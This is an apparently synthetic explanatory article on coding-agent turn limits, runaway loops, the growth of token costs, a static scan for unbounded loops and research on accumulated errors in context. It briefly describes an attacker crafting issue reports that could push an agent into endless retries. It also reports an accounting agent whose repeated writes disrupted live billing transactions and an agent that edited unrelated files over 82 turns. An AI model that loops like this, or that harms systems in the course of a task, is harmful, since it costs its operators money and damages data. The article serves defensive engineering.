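# Turn limits and runaway loops in coding agents

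## The agent loop and what counts as a turn

A coding agent is software that does programming work, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, by connecting a large language model to a code base and to tools for changing it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. After a person types a request, the agent reads files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back, often with no further help. It calls the model a few times for a small question and sometimes hundreds of times for a large job.

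In the simplest design, only the model's output can end the loop. A turn limit is a maximum number of rounds that the program around the model enforces, whatever the model does. Without an effective limit, an agent can get stuck in a runaway loop, where it keeps calling the model or running tools without getting closer to finishing.

### How the loop works

A language model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program around the model opens files and runs commands. Engineers call this program the harness, or sometimes the scaffold.

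Work starts when the harness puts together the context, meaning everything the model gets to see on one call: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and, later on, the history of the run so far. The model answers with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both. A tool call is a request to run something, for example a shell command or an edit to a particular file. The harness runs whatever the model has requested, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. When an answer contains no tool call, the harness takes its text as the final reply and stops. In pseudocode:

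```
context = instructions + tool_descriptions + user_request
repeat:
    answer = call_model(context)
    add answer to context
    if answer has no tool calls:       # <== the model decides here
        return answer.text
    for each tool_call in answer:
        result = run(tool_call)
        add result to context
```

The harness runs the marked line, but the model's latest output determines which branch it takes. The line doesn't check whether the tests pass or whether the code has changed, so the model can end the loop too early or too late. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied three agents working on bugs and found that one of them, OpenHands, sometimes wrote a test to reproduce the bug but never checked that the test did so. In Codex, the final reply may be a follow-up question to the user instead of an answer, according to Bolin (2026)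 in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. With a turn limit, the harness also counts the rounds and ends the loop when the count reaches the maximum.

The large vendors describe nearly the same loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, sets it out in five steps, and so does OpenAI's *Running agents*, with the addition that one agent may hand the work over to another, in which case the loop carries on with the new one. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven of them, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, use this loop as their main structure. (The research literature calls it ReAct, for reasoning and acting.)

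In some other designs, the model alone does not determine how long the work goes on. Agentless sends each task through ten fixed stages with no feedback between them. Aider leaves the choice of files to the user and waits for a person before each new cycle of edits. Eleven of the 13 agents also combine more than one kind of loop, so the few lines above are often only one part of a real agent, and something outside them may restart the loop.

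### What the model sees on each call

The harness has to send the history every time because the model keeps nothing from previous calls. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the harness adds only to the end. The context therefore grows with every round, and each call tends to cost more than the last.

Engineers measure the size of a context in tokens. A token is a number that stands for a piece of text, often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The programming site indepth.dev points out that thirty rounds don't correspond to a fixed number of tokens, since the total depends on which files the agent reads and what its commands print.

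A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output. When the history approaches that limit, a harness can use compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary so the run can continue. Anthropic's kit does this automatically. It keeps the most recent exchanges and the key decisions, but specific instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. Codex also compacts once the token count passes a threshold. A side effect is that a run making no progress can continue past the point where a full window would have stopped it.

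In a small experiment, indepth.dev gave the same model the same bug to fix, with the harness assembling the context in different ways. When the harness cut every tool result to its first 500 characters, the agent failed in all three trials. When it left the three newest results whole and cut only the older ones, the agent succeeded in all three. Three trials on one task are too few to rank the methods in general, but they show that a model that fails under one harness may succeed under another.

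An agent can also start a second agent, called a subagent, to do part of its task. The subagent usually starts with a fresh context, runs its own loop and returns only a final report. In Anthropic's kit, the main agent receives that report as an ordinary tool result. A single tool call by the main agent can therefore involve many rounds of the subagent's loop.

### A repair in four turns

Anthropic illustrates the loop with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where `auth.ts` is a file of program code.

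| Turn | What the model requests | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Three tests fail |
| 2 | Read `auth.ts` and `auth.test.ts` | The contents of both files enter the context |
| 3 | Edit `auth.ts`, then run the tests again | All three tests pass |
| Final | No tool call, only a short report | The user gets the report and the loop ends |

Anthropic describes this as four turns, three with tool calls and one with text only, but its turn limit counts only the turns with tool calls. If the limit is two, the harness runs the tests, reads the two files and stops, because the edit belongs to the third turn. The model has requested everything it needs to find the fault, but the file on disk is unchanged. A limit of three would be enough, since the closing report does not count.

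Now suppose the model makes the same five tool calls one at a time. It runs the tests in the first turn, reads `auth.ts` in the second and reads `auth.test.ts` in the third. The limit of three turns, which was enough before, now stops the run before the edit. The planned work is the same in both cases, so a turn limit caps work only roughly. It is a fairly precise cap on the number of times the harness goes back to the model.

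This is why a turn and a tool call need separate names. TanStack's *maxIterations*, a limit for agents written in TypeScript, counts model turns rather than tool calls, and one turn may contain many calls. Anthropic's harness can run several file reads from one turn at the same time, while it runs edits and shell commands one after another, but either way they belong to a single turn. Where in the loop the harness checks the count also matters. According to *strands.types.agent*, the agent-building kit Strands Agents checks it at the start of each round, so tools from the previous round always finish before the limit takes effect.

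### Other meanings of the word

A session is the whole conversation between a user and an agent, and it may include many user messages. Each message can set off many turns, and each turn contains at least one tool call. The repair of `auth.ts` took one session and one user message, with five tool calls over three turns.

"Turn" also has a conversational meaning, in which the user has a turn and then the machine has one. Bolin uses the word for everything between the user's input and the agent's reply, and notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in that span. By this count, the whole repair of `auth.ts` is one turn. *Prompt Turn*, part of the Agent Client Protocol standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them from, also uses the term for the full span and counts the requests to the model within it separately.

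OpenAI's documentation for its Agents SDK uses "turn" in both senses. The general guide equates one run with one "application-level turn", but in the Python version of *Running agents*, the `max_turns` parameter limits the passes through the loop within a single run. Conversational turns also don't always match user messages one to one. In OpenAI's session-based service for agents, a message to an idle session starts a new turn, but a message that arrives while the agent is working only steers the turn already in progress.

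Thirty turns may mean thirty rounds of the agent loop, or thirty user requests that each trigger hundreds of rounds. Only the first meaning is useful for stopping an agent, because a cap on user requests would not stop a run that never returns to the user. In this sense, a turn is one round of the loop, in which the model responds with one or more tool calls, the harness runs them, and the results go back to the model.

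### The forms a runaway loop takes

An agent works by repeating a loop, so a long run is not in itself a fault. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the failure as a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tools or further agents without an effective stopping condition. The paper does not count an exit as a bound if the model's output controls it, so the marked line in the pseudocode above does not qualify. Without a bound, an agent can fail to make progress in several ways, all of which leave traces in the trajectory, the full, ordered record of a run's answers, tool calls and results.

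- The agent makes the same call over and over, for instance reading a file that has not changed since it last read it, an example from Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, who studied coding agents in daily use at Meta.
- It makes an edit, undoes it and makes it again while the tests go on failing, a pattern known as thrashing in *IDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 80 programming tasks.
- It explores without end, opening and summarising one file after another, and never commits to a change.
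- It retries after an error that cannot clear, as when a command needs a permission that the agent lacks and every new attempt meets the same refusal.
- Agents keep starting other agents, each of which passes its part of the task on again, so that the number of runs grows and the main agent never gets a finished result.

Some of these are hard to tell from ordinary work. Coding agents mostly explore anyway. On *IDE-Bench*, the 15 models spent between 58 and 99 percent of their rounds reading, searching or testing without attempting an edit. Bouzenia and Pradel found repeated searches in all three agents they studied. Some were reasonable because the earlier search had failed, but in other cases the agent had found something and did not act on it.

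The program that calls the model can also be at fault. Hou and colleagues describe an open-source project, LiteRAG, that asks the model for a plan and asks again whenever it cannot parse the reply. It discards the parser's error and sets no limit on the number of attempts. It also returns to the same request when a plan is rejected, so the run moves past this step only when a plan parses and is not rejected.

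## Why a run can go on without end, and what that costs

When a harness retries without a limit, as the one in LiteRAG does, every attempt adds the cost of a new model call. Because the context grows during a run, one run of 100 turns costs considerably more than five runs of 20 turns each.

### How the cost grows

Let S be the number of tokens in the fixed part of the context: the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Let g be the number of tokens that each turn adds, counting both the model's answer and the tool results. The first call reads S tokens, the second S + g, the third S + 2g, and so on. Over n turns the model reads

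```
total input tokens = n·S + g·n(n−1)/2
```

The factor n(n−1)/2 is the sum 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n−1), the total number of times the calls reread an earlier turn.

If, for illustration, the model reads a fixed 15,000 tokens every turn and each turn adds 1,500 tokens to the history, then over 20 turns it reads 300,000 fixed tokens and 285,000 tokens of history, or 585,000 in total. Over 100 turns, it reads 1,500,000 fixed tokens and 7,425,000 tokens of history. The total is 8,925,000, about 15 times as many tokens for five times as many turns.

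The fixed part of the sum and the history part are equal at 1 + 2S/g turns, which is 21 turns in this example. In shorter runs the fixed part is larger, and the total rises not much faster than the number of turns. In longer runs the history is larger, and doubling the turns comes close to quadrupling the total. Going from 100 turns to 200 raises it from 8.9 million tokens to 32.9 million.

The late turns matter most to someone setting a limit. In the last 20 turns of the 100-turn run, the agent read 2,985,000 tokens, about five times as many as in the first 20. If the agent got stuck early, most of the money went on turns long after a person would have given up.

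The token total also depends on when a large piece of text enters the history. Anthropic warns that one long file, or one command that prints a lot, can add thousands of tokens at once. If a test command prints a 10,000-token log in turn 5 of a 100-turn run, the remaining 95 calls all include that log, which adds 950,000 tokens to the total.

The formula covers only input tokens. Vendors charge separately for the tokens a model generates, and that charge grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. Tools may add costs, such as machine time for a test suite, and each subagent adds its own input cost, calculated with its own S and g. Turns also vary a lot in size, so the formula is better for showing how cost grows than for forecasting the bill for a particular task.

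### What caching and compaction change

With prompt caching, the vendor stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt starts with exactly the same tokens. Anthropic's agent-building kit automatically caches whatever stays the same from turn to turn, such as standing instructions and tool definitions. The history can be cached too if the harness only adds to the end of it, as Codex normally does.

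Let r be the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. If everything repeated comes from the cache, each call after the first pays the full price only for the g tokens that are new. The cost, expressed in full-price tokens, becomes

```
S + (n−1)·g + r·[(n−1)·S + g·(n−1)(n−2)/2]
```

Any surcharge for storing tokens in the cache would multiply the first two terms. Rates differ between vendors and models, so readers should use the r from their own price list. The table assumes r = 0.1, a 90% discount, with no surcharge.

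| Turns | No caching | Only the fixed part cached | Everything repeated cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 585,000 | 328,500 | 97,650 |
| 100 | 8,925,000 | 7,588,500 | 1,039,650 |
| 200 | 32,850,000 | 30,163,500 | 3,567,150 |

Caching only the fixed part of the input saves 44 percent at 20 turns but 8 percent at 200, because by then nearly all the input is history. Full caching saves far more, but it only multiplies the squared term by r, so the cost still grows with the square of the number of turns. With a 90 percent discount, 100 fully cached turns cost about as much as 29 uncached ones, so the same money buys only a little over three times as many turns.

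Full caching is also the best case. A cache match has to start at the first token, so if the harness changes something early in the history, everything after the change counts as new. A harness that shortens old tool results to save space, as in the indepth.dev experiment, sends fewer tokens but may lose the caching discount on many of the tokens it still sends.

Compaction changes the formula by limiting the size of the context. Suppose the harness replaces the history with a 15,000-token summary whenever the context reaches 90,000 tokens. The context drops to 30,000 tokens, climbs back to 90,000 over the next 40 turns, and drops again. After the first compaction, the average call reads 60,000 tokens, however long the run lasts. Excluding the calls that write the summaries, 100 turns read about 5.4 million tokens instead of 8.9 million.

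Compaction removes the squared growth, but it also removes a stopping point. Without compaction, a model with a 200,000-token window would run out of room after 124 turns in this example, having read about 13.3 million tokens. That limit is crude and expensive, but it does stop the run. With compaction, the same agent can reach 1,000 turns and about 60 million tokens, and it can still keep going. Adding full caching lowers the cost to a little under 8,000 full-price tokens per turn, which is cheap for one turn, but the total cost of the run still has no upper bound.

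### Why the model's decision to stop is not a limit

An enforced turn limit, set before the run starts, guarantees that the run will not exceed that number of turns. If the model decides when to stop, it will probably have stopped by then, but this isn't guaranteed.

If an agent has a 5 percent chance of finishing on each turn, whatever happened before, its runs last 20 turns on average, but about 0.6 percent of them go past 100 turns. A team that starts 1,000 runs a day would see about six of these long runs daily, each costing at least 15 times as much as a 20-turn run. Raising the chance of finishing makes long runs rarer but doesn't rule them out.

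Real runs are probably worse than this, because the turns are not independent. Whatever kept the model from finishing on one turn, such as a test that can't pass or a permission it doesn't have, is usually still there on the next.

Anthropic's kit sets no limit on turns or spending unless the developer adds one. Without a limit, the loop runs until the model finishes by itself. According to the documentation, this is fine for well-defined tasks but risky for open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase". A request like that has no natural end, since there is nearly always something left to improve.

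A loop may still never end if a more objective test replaces the model's judgement about when to stop. "Repeat until the tests pass" is a sensible goal, but the tests may never pass. Hou and colleagues sort loops by what keeps them going: a fixed rule in the program, the model's output, a tool's result, an error, the state of some outside system, or a mixture of these. Of these, only the fixed rule can guarantee that the loop ends.

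Outsiders can influence most of the other signals too. In the threat model that Hou and colleagues use, an attacker can't change the agent's code or settings but can send it documents, web addresses or issue reports. If a coding agent works on issue reports from the public, a carefully written report might lead it to repeat a tool call or retry a failing step again and again.

### Unbounded loops in published agent code

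Hou and colleagues searched published source code for what they call infinite agentic loops, to find out whether real projects have this weakness. A feedback path is any route that leads back to another round. It counts as an infinite agentic loop if no effective limit covers it and it reaches something costly, such as a model call, or something that keeps growing, such as the message history. Such a loop may stop after two rounds on most days, but nothing guarantees that it will.

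Their tool, IAL-SCAN, looks for such loops by reading Python code without running it. It first records each project's loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, exits and limits. Finding these takes more than a search for the word `while`, because many agents use a framework, a library that supplies the loop. The developer registers a tool in one file, and the framework calls it later from somewhere else. IAL-SCAN has built-in descriptions of eight frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and uses them to fill in the missing connections.

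The tool then joins these facts into a graph, with arrows showing what can lead to what. It looks for groups of points where the arrows lead from each point to every other. Each group is a possible loop. At this stage IAL-SCAN ignores exits, because an exit only describes how repetition might end.

For each possible loop, it identifies what decides whether the program repeats the loop, then looks for a limit on that decision or on the run containing the loop. It drops any loop that has such a limit. A language model, GPT-5.5 in the main experiment, then reviews the rest, but it can only remove candidates, and only for reasons that the code supports. Two of the researchers checked the remaining findings by hand.

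The scan covered 6,549 application repositories, excluding tutorials and frameworks, with 33 million lines of code. The first stage produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. The model's review cut these to 74 findings, and the manual check confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In the six false alarms, the loop was real but had a limit that was hard to spot, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

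| Pattern | Confirmed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without a limit | 17 | An error or a rejected answer sends the program back to the model |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | The loop continues as long as the model requests tools |
| Chat between agents without a limit | 14 | One agent's message triggers another agent's reply |
| Workflow loop without an effective limit | 9 | Steps in a fixed workflow lead back to an earlier step |
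| Message re-entry | 7 | A message sends execution back into the same process |
| Runner, delegation or evaluator feedback | 5 | An outer process runs an agent again, or agents pass work on |

Retries are the largest group, but a developer checking for runaway loops would probably start with the main agent loop and might never look at the error handling.

Hou and colleagues also recorded the possible effects of each loop, and one loop can have several. They judged that 65 of the 68 loops could run up large model bills, and 65 could tie up the model service and make other users wait. Nineteen could fill the context window, and five could use up the allowance of an outside service. These are possible effects inferred from the code, not measured losses.

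The 47 affected projects are about 0.7 percent of those scanned. IAL-SCAN looks for places where the code permits an unlimited loop, and some of those may never cause trouble in practice, so this share doesn't show how often agents get stuck. When Hou and colleagues reviewed the extra alerts from two other detection methods, they also found seven real loops that IAL-SCAN had missed. The tool handles only Python and the eight frameworks. Its results also vary between runs because the language model's review varies, and two repeat runs on the same candidates found 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops.

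IAL-SCAN's largest omission is loops in which the agent keeps working but makes no progress. It leaves these out deliberately, because nobody can detect them from the source code. An agent with a limit of 500 turns that spends all 500 making and undoing the same edit would pass the scan. Many of the failures that users of coding agents are likely to encounter are of this kind.

### An example from the scan

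One of the confirmed loops is in bisheng, an open-source project, in a function that sends requests to models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Hou and colleagues reproduce the code. In simplified form it does this:

```
finish_reason = None
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    result = call_model(messages)
    finish_reason = result.finish_reason     # <== comes from the model
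    for tool_call in result.tool_calls:
        if tool_call.name == "$web_search":
            add result and tool_call.arguments to messages
        else:
            break                            # leaves only the inner loop
return result
```

The function calls the model and checks why the model's answer ended. If the model requested a web search, the function adds the request to the messages and calls the model again with the longer history. It returns only when an answer ends for a reason other than a tool call. The function has no limit on rounds or time, so it keeps running as long as the model keeps requesting searches, and each call costs more than the last.

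The `break` doesn't prevent an endless run, because it ends only the inner loop, which goes through the tool calls in a single answer. The outer `while` loop keeps running. If the model's only request is for some other tool, the function adds nothing to the messages and `finish_reason` is still "tool_calls". The next call then sends the model the same context, and the model may well give the same answer.

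The loop also runs inside this function, which the rest of the program treats as a single model call. Even if an agent built on top of the function had a strict limit of 30 turns, its harness would count the whole loop as part of one turn.

### Checking that a limit covers the loop

The bisheng loop can run inside a single turn, where an outer turn limit doesn't stop it. Hou and colleagues describe the opposite case, a loop outside the limit. In their example, an agent with a turn limit submits its work to an evaluator, which can send it back for another attempt. The limit applies to each attempt but doesn't restrict the number of attempts.

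Suppose the agent may take 20 turns per attempt, and the evaluator rejects its work nine times before accepting the tenth version. The agent may have used 200 turns without exceeding its limit. By the formula above, without caching, the ten attempts read up to 5.85 million tokens if each starts with a fresh context, and up to 32.85 million if the history carries over between attempts.

A long session can also run without end despite an ordinary turn limit. In Anthropic's kit, a program can send the agent further messages while it works. If a message is still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit, the harness resets the turn count to zero and starts on that message. This is reasonable when a person is typing the messages, but if a script sends a new one every time the agent stops, the turn limit no longer limits the whole run.

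A limit covers a loop only if every pass through the loop uses up some of it, nothing resets it while the loop is running, and reaching it actually ends the loop. A reader can check this on their own agent in five steps:

1. List every route that leads back to a model call. Besides the main loop, look for retries after errors, reviewers that return work, subagents that can start more agents, and scripts or scheduled jobs that restart the agent.
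2. For each route, find out what decides whether the program goes round again. If it is the model's answer, a test result, an error or the state of an outside service, treat it as an exit and keep looking for a limit.
3. Find the count, timer or budget that applies to that route. Check that every pass uses some of it and that a new attempt doesn't start it again from zero.
4. Follow the code past the point where the limit takes effect. A single request to Anthropic's kit raises an error when it reaches the turn limit, and an outer loop that catches the error and tries again has undone the limit.
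5. Test it. Set the limit very low, replace the model with a stand-in that always requests a harmless tool call, and see whether the entire program stops. Then try a stand-in that always returns text the program can't parse, which tests the retries.

The last step matters most because a limit can look right in the settings and still be in the wrong place. It also costs almost nothing because it doesn't use a real model.

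A coding agent can help with the first four steps but shouldn't make the final decision. Hou and colleagues gave Codex three minutes per project to look for the same loops in the 264 projects with candidates. It found 50 of the 68 confirmed loops but raised 140 alerts, and in 75 projects it ran out of time or hit an error. Longer sessions or newer models might do better.

When a program has many nested loops, a limit on total time or money is easier to get right than a separate count for each loop, since every pass takes time and nearly every pass costs money. Anthropic's spending limit, for example, counts subagents' costs towards the same total. Hou and colleagues still recommend separate caps on retries and on the size of the history, and these caps stop a small fault before it uses up the budget for the whole task.

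### The accounting agent

A widely reported case from 2026 shows how quickly costs can add up in an unlimited loop, though it did not involve a coding agent. A financial-services company was using an AI agent to sort out anomalies in its accounting ledger when the agent came across a corrupted null value, a damaged entry in a field with no data. Its formatting tool failed on the record, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges.

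These details come from *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a second-hand account by the head of a company that runs its own agents. Churchill attributes the case to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant. A news article on the same report, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), gives the same amount in its headline. The company that received the bill is anonymous, so the $50,000 figure is better evidence that such losses happen than of their typical size.

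The agent tried again because a tool had failed, not because anyone had attacked it. This resembles the retry loops that make up the largest group in the IAL-SCAN results.

The figures work out to more than four calls a second, at a little over $3 each. An agent that waits several seconds for each model response could not reach that rate by making one call at a time. Churchill describes each attempt as a burst of paid calls, which would explain the rate. A turn limit would have capped the attempts but not the calls in each burst, so an agent like this also needs a limit on calls or spending.

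The timing of the check matters too. The agent was spending more than $800 a minute, so a ten-minute delay in responding to a billing alert would have cost over $8,000. Churchill recommends that the program check the total spend and the rate of calls before each paid action, and stop and alert a person if the next call would exceed a limit.

Besides running up the bill, the agent disrupted live transactions with its repeated attempts, because it could write directly to the company's billing databases. A limit can prevent further writes but can't undo earlier ones, so Churchill would let such an agent only propose corrections and have a person or a second check apply them.

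## How failed attempts in the context lead to further errors

Failed attempts add to the bill and stay in the context. After a while, a stuck agent is working from a history made up largely of failed edits, error messages and wrong explanations.

A history of failed attempts can make the model's next answer worse in three ways. It is long, and models tend to use long contexts less well than short ones, whatever they contain. Much of it is no longer relevant and can cause the model to miss the few lines that are. It also contains the model's own mistakes, which make further mistakes more likely. Researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

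In an ordinary run all three get worse together, so watching an agent fail doesn't show which one caused the failure. The cause matters in practice. Compaction, for example, shortens the context, but if the summary keeps a wrong diagnosis of the bug, the model will probably keep working from it.

### Length and irrelevant text

To produce each token, a model weights the earlier tokens in the context through a mechanism called attention. A longer context spreads attention over more tokens, which is a common explanation for the loss of accuracy, but it can't be the only one. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Du and colleagues in which performance fell even when the added tokens were blank space, or when the researchers masked them so that the model could not draw on them. Distance within the context seems to do harm by itself.

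Irrelevant text does harm by giving the model other material to build on. Shi and colleagues, whom Serval also cites, showed experimentally in 2023 that irrelevant sentences lower performance. Tool results add a lot of irrelevant text to an agent's context. On *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks with real software tools, most models succeeded less often in runs where a tool returned an overlong result. Those runs may also have involved harder tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

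Serval's own experiment comes closer to isolating the effect. It used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without thinking, the private reasoning that many newer models write before they reply. The model received 400 records, one per message. For each, it had to write a line with the number of records so far, the record's code, the sum of two numbers and a copied string, and flag any code that had come up before. Its own answers stayed in the context.

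In 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the model never got the count wrong. Serval then placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs. On one of the two computers, 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had a wrong count. Errors in the codes and sums didn't noticeably increase. The block was added only to the current message, not the history, so at step 100 it lengthened the prompt from about 5,900 tokens to about 6,700, in a context window of 40,960.

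Useful text can also cause errors. When the block listed the codes already seen, the model made fewer mistakes about duplicates but lost count in all 20 runs. When the block repeated the task's rules, the model made a mistake about duplicates within 25 steps in each of eight runs. A harness that adds reminders or search results to every message could cause similar errors.

Cleaning up the context may not make much difference on coding tasks of ordinary size. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared several ways of managing the context on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. With a 128,000-token window, the methods differed only slightly in how many runs failed, and runs failed at similar stages of the work.

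### Errors that breed errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of errors from that of length. They gave models a task so simple that failure could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge. The context held a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

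They scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. The example below, with invented values, shows the difference.

| Turn | Word | Number | Correct history | History with an error in turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | chair | −5 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | river | 20 | 27 counts as correct | 29 counts as correct |

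A model that goes from 9 to 29 has made no new mistake, so a drop in this score means that the model is making new errors, not only carrying an old one forward.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without thinking. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Some decline is unavoidable, because a model that gets each turn right with the same probability p has a chance of p to the power t of getting through t turns without a mistake. But the accuracy of single turns also fell as the runs went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

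To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and controlled how many were wrong. If every planted answer is correct, a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from length. If they then plant more wrong answers at the same length, any further drop at turn 100 comes from the errors.

Even with a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as the rate of planted errors rose. Larger models coped better with length but were at least as sensitive to the errors, and possibly more so. This was also true of very large models when they answered without thinking.

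The proposed explanation is that models are trained largely to predict the text most likely to follow what is already there, so a list full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Gemma3 models also copied the format of earlier answers. When their history showed only bare answers, they stopped reasoning step by step, even though the instructions called for it.

Planted errors also mislead models on harder questions. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into earlier turns before asking models to solve spatial puzzles or advanced science problems. Even models that had been confident of the right answer, including commercial ones, could switch to a wrong one. A model's accuracy without the planted answers poorly predicted its accuracy with them.

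There is less evidence from agents doing real tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. They judged that about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) looked like self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are estimates based on reading the runs, and an agent can repeat itself for other reasons, such as having no better move.

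### Thinking, self-checks and shorter histories

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not self-condition in the running-sum task. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right result, which may weaken its habit of continuing a pattern. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each turn afresh, and its reasoning did not refer back to earlier ones.

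This is the best reason to doubt that self-conditioning matters for today's coding agents, most of which use thinking models. But the running sum is an unusually easy case, because almost nothing in the history matters. A coding agent needs its history to know which files it has read, what it has changed and why the last test failed. The history also contains its current diagnosis of the bug, and a model that thinks carefully from a wrong diagnosis can still produce a wrong edit. Sinha and colleagues leave open what happens when an agent takes varied actions instead of repeating one.

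Asking the models to check their own work did not solve the problem. In one version of the task, the prompt told the model to verify its previous total on every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner, and their performance then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved. They often failed at the check, sometimes by making new arithmetic errors while recalculating.

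Sinha and colleagues used a sliding window to limit Gemma3-12B's context to the most recent turns, and the fewer turns the window included, the longer the model kept working correctly. This suits their task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. In a coding run, however, the cause of the bug may be in a file that the agent read 40 turns ago. In the indepth.dev experiment, which used a milder version of this approach, cutting only the older tool results was enough for the agent to succeed.

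### How long one wrong value lasts

The scoring in the running-sum experiment deliberately excludes inherited errors, but they matter just as much to someone using an agent. If the model wrongly writes in turn 10 that a function is never called, every later turn may rely on that claim.

Serval measured this kind of persistence with the record-counting task. At about step 100, the program added 10 to the count in one of the model's answers before storing the answer in the history. Sixteen to 20 steps later, the model's count was still 10 too high in all 20 runs. When every later message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model's count was correct again within two steps in all 20 runs.

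The reminder also kept irrelevant text from disrupting the count. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant block in every message, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. It went wrong in 19 when Serval added neutral text as long as the reminder, and in none when it added the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that went wrong in that condition, five never recovered. Eight stayed correct for at least five steps, but four of those later failed again.

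The correct count came from the experimenter's program, and nothing similar can check whether a coding agent's diagnosis is right. But a harness can run the tests or list the changed files and show the model the current result, so that the model doesn't depend on what it wrote earlier. It is still unclear whether this helps as much in coding, because Serval tested one small model, without thinking, on a count that only goes up by one.

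### Wrong turns in conversation

Laban and colleagues (2025) reported a similar failure to recover in conversations between models and users. They compared giving a model all of a task's requirements at once with revealing them over several messages. A turn here is an exchange with the user, not a round of the agent loop. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) puts the drop in performance at about 30 percent for all the models tested.

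Most of the loss was in consistency. According to *SeDT* (2026), another follow-up, the models' aptitude, or their performance in their better attempts, fell by only 16 percent. Their unreliability, the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task, rose by 112 percent. The models could often still do the task, but success depended much more on how a particular conversation went.

Later work has reproduced the effect but disagrees about its cause. *Intent Mismatch* argues that the models misread what the simulated users wanted, and the users never corrected a wrong assumption, rather than that the models lack the ability to hold a long conversation. Rewriting the users' messages to make the intention clear largely restored performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five small models, using their own answers to the complete instructions as the guide, and closed most of the gap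 on this kind of incomplete request. This means training can correct at least some of the failure.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on coding. It used 75 programming tasks in which a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually while inspecting the agent's work. With all the requirements given at the start, GPT 5.5 solved 48 percent of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 51 percent. When the requirements came gradually, they solved 25 and 27 percent, even though they took three to four times as many steps and used high reasoning effort.

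Only part of that drop can come from errors in the context. The team had GPT 5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs. Forgotten requirements made up about a third of the labels, and ordinary programming mistakes made up another third. Wrong assumptions and misunderstandings accounted for about 14 percent. In another 12 percent, the simulated user had never mentioned the missed requirement, which is a fault in the test. Forgetting something from an earlier message looks more like an effect of length or clutter than of self-conditioning.

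### 82 turns on one bug

The experiments so far mostly use simple tasks or add errors on purpose. Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, describe what an accumulation of mistakes looks like in an actual coding run. The task, sympy-22456, comes from SWE-bench and concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy needs to be able to take an object apart and rebuild it from its pieces, and this failed for a class called `String`. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had no turn limit. It went wrong as follows:

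1. It reproduced the bug and got a `TypeError` with the message "No value for 'text' given and attribute has no default". It also saw that the object's list of arguments, `args`, was empty.
2. It didn't investigate why the list was empty. It treated the error message as the problem and concluded that the fault lay in calling `s.func()` without arguments.
3. It spent dozens of turns rewriting `__new__`, the method that creates the object, in `String` and its parent classes. The rewrites caused new errors of other types, `NameError` and `AttributeError`.
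4. It began repairing its own damage. A fix for one `TypeError` caused a problem in `__eq__`, which compares objects, and that led to another in `__hash__`.
5. It tried to change unrelated files such as `cnodes.py`, and got caught in loops of undoing its edits and trying them again.
6. It stopped after 82 turns with an incorrect patch.

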